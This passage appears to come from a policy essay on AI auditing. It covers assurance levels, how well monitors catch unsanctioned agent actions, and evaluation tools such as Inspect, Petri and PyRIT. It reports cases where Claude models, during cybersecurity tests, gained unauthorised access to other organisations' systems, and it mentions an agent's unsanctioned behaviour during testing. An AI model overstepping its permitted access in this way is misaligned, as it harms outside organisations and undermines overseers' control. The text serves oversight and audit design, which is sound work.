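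The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, and the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides at the lower levels but could rule out significant deception at the highest. Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline, with the second as a near-term goal for leading developers. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise", and they propose a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

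To illustrate the difference between the two approaches, suppose a developer's standard requires an automated monitor to read every internal agent session. An auditor samples 500 sessions, finds that the monitor ran in all of them, and passes the control as working 100 per cent of the time. A second auditor also checks those sessions for unsanctioned actions, finds them in 20, and reports that the monitor flagged only 8 of the 20, or 40 per cent. The Accord calls for auditors to assess whether controls are working, which could mean either that the monitor runs or that it catches unsanctioned actions.

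Two auditors with this much freedom might reach opposite conclusions about the same company, and the company would prefer to hire the more lenient one. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a standard process, disclosure of financial ties and limits on shopping for auditors. Some of the paper's 40-odd contributors work for organisations, including the company behind AIUC-1, that test, certify or insure AI systems and would gain from more auditing. According to the paper, being listed as an author doesn't imply endorsement of all its claims. The proposal is only a design, so there is no evidence yet that such audits prevent harm.

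### Three ways the toolkits might affect frontier risk

Toolkits could plausibly draw attention away from frontier risk, but the evidence that they do is weak. A board that sees a compliance score of 92 per cent under the heading "responsible AI" may feel that it has dealt with AI risk in general, and a legislator might feel the same about an industry full of certificates. But the people who fill in a bank's template would not otherwise be testing whether models can help make bioweapons, so the template takes no time away from that work. Toolkits are more likely to displace frontier safety work inside Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where both may need the same specialists. Budgets and staff numbers from those companies would help to show whether this is happening.

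Procedural audits of frontier developers resemble the toolkits, since in both cases a company adopts a list of controls and an outsider checks that they are operating. That doesn't show that the toolkits supplied the template, and both the toolkits and the Accord probably inherited the approach from financial auditing. Banks have long combined internal controls, an internal audit team, an external auditor and a board committee, and the Accord's four layers follow that pattern closely. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) quotes the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". On that view, companies come to prefer controls that leave neat records, regardless of which vendor's software they use.

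The more serious danger is that the Accord's private standards gain legal weight. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. If the six signatories agree on a standard in January, each could cite it as such a practice, and California's attorney general might find it hard to argue that the whole industry is wrong. Regulators could prevent this predicted case of legal endogeneity at the frontier by judging the standard before they accept it.

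Third, toolkits may help by making it normal to keep logs and incident records. The evidence for this is better, though it comes from a developer's own logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It then widened the search to about 481 million, used a first scan to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. The wider search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious.

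Nobody could have done this without stored transcripts, but storing them wasn't enough to bring every incident to light. The first scan missed the fourth incident, from January 2026, and Anthropic found the relevant transcripts only in August, while collecting material to share with METR, an outside evaluator. Reading 9.2 million transcripts at a minute each would take a person about 153,000 hours, so some automatic review is unavoidable. Here, one Anthropic model checked the records of others, and an auditor would want to test how many planted incidents it could find.

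Cloud toolkits could spread this ability to thousands of firms. If the bank's agent misused another company's website, a Purview log might let the bank find out what happened and tell the model's developer, who might then look for the same behaviour elsewhere. The bank has to switch logging on, keep the records long enough and store them where the agent can't edit them, and somebody has to pass the report on. A template that asked whether the bank had reported an agent's misbehaviour to the developer would probably do more for frontier safety than another control on encryption.

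### Evaluation tools from developers and public bodies

Auditors who want to set their own criteria need software for testing models. Some of the best is free, including Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, released in 2024. A tester gives Inspect a set of tasks, a method for the model to attempt them and a rule for scoring the results. Inspect can run an agent in a closed-off environment and log each message and tool call, so another tester can see how the agent got its score.

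Developers and vendors also publish testing tools. Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, uses one AI model to play a user and invent a situation with simulated tools. A second model grades the conversation for behaviour such as deception. Microsoft's PyRIT sends a system large numbers of attack messages and records which ones succeed, and Microsoft built it into Foundry's red-teaming agent. A bank could therefore use a vendor's toolkit for adversarial testing as well as checklists, although the toolkit's standard tests mostly check for the kinds of content that filters block.

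| | Inspect | Petri | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | UK AI Security Institute | Anthropic | Microsoft |
| Does the publisher sell AI models or services? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main use | Building and running many kinds of test | Looking for troubling behaviour in simulated situations | Attacking a system to find weaknesses |
| Who decides what result is acceptable? | The tester | The tester | The tester |

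The public and private tools in the table overlap. Petri runs on Inspect, so a developer's test already depends on a government's code, and anyone can read and change the code of all three tools. Like Fairlearn, the software doesn't set a pass mark. A developer could run an easy test in Inspect and truthfully report that it had used the government's tool, but that wouldn't show that its model was safe, just as a bank's use of Fairlearn doesn't show that its model is fair.

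Public ownership matters more for the choice of test. Anthropic decided which behaviours Petri's grader looks for by default, and a company may overlook the behaviour that would embarrass it most. The Institute has no model to sell, and it publishes unwelcome results about its own work, including an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during its testing of Claude Mythos 5. However, it needs developers' cooperation to test models before release, because no British law requires them to hand models over. An outside auditor can replace Anthropic's list of behaviours with its own in an afternoon, but it needs the developer's permission to use that list on an unreleased model.
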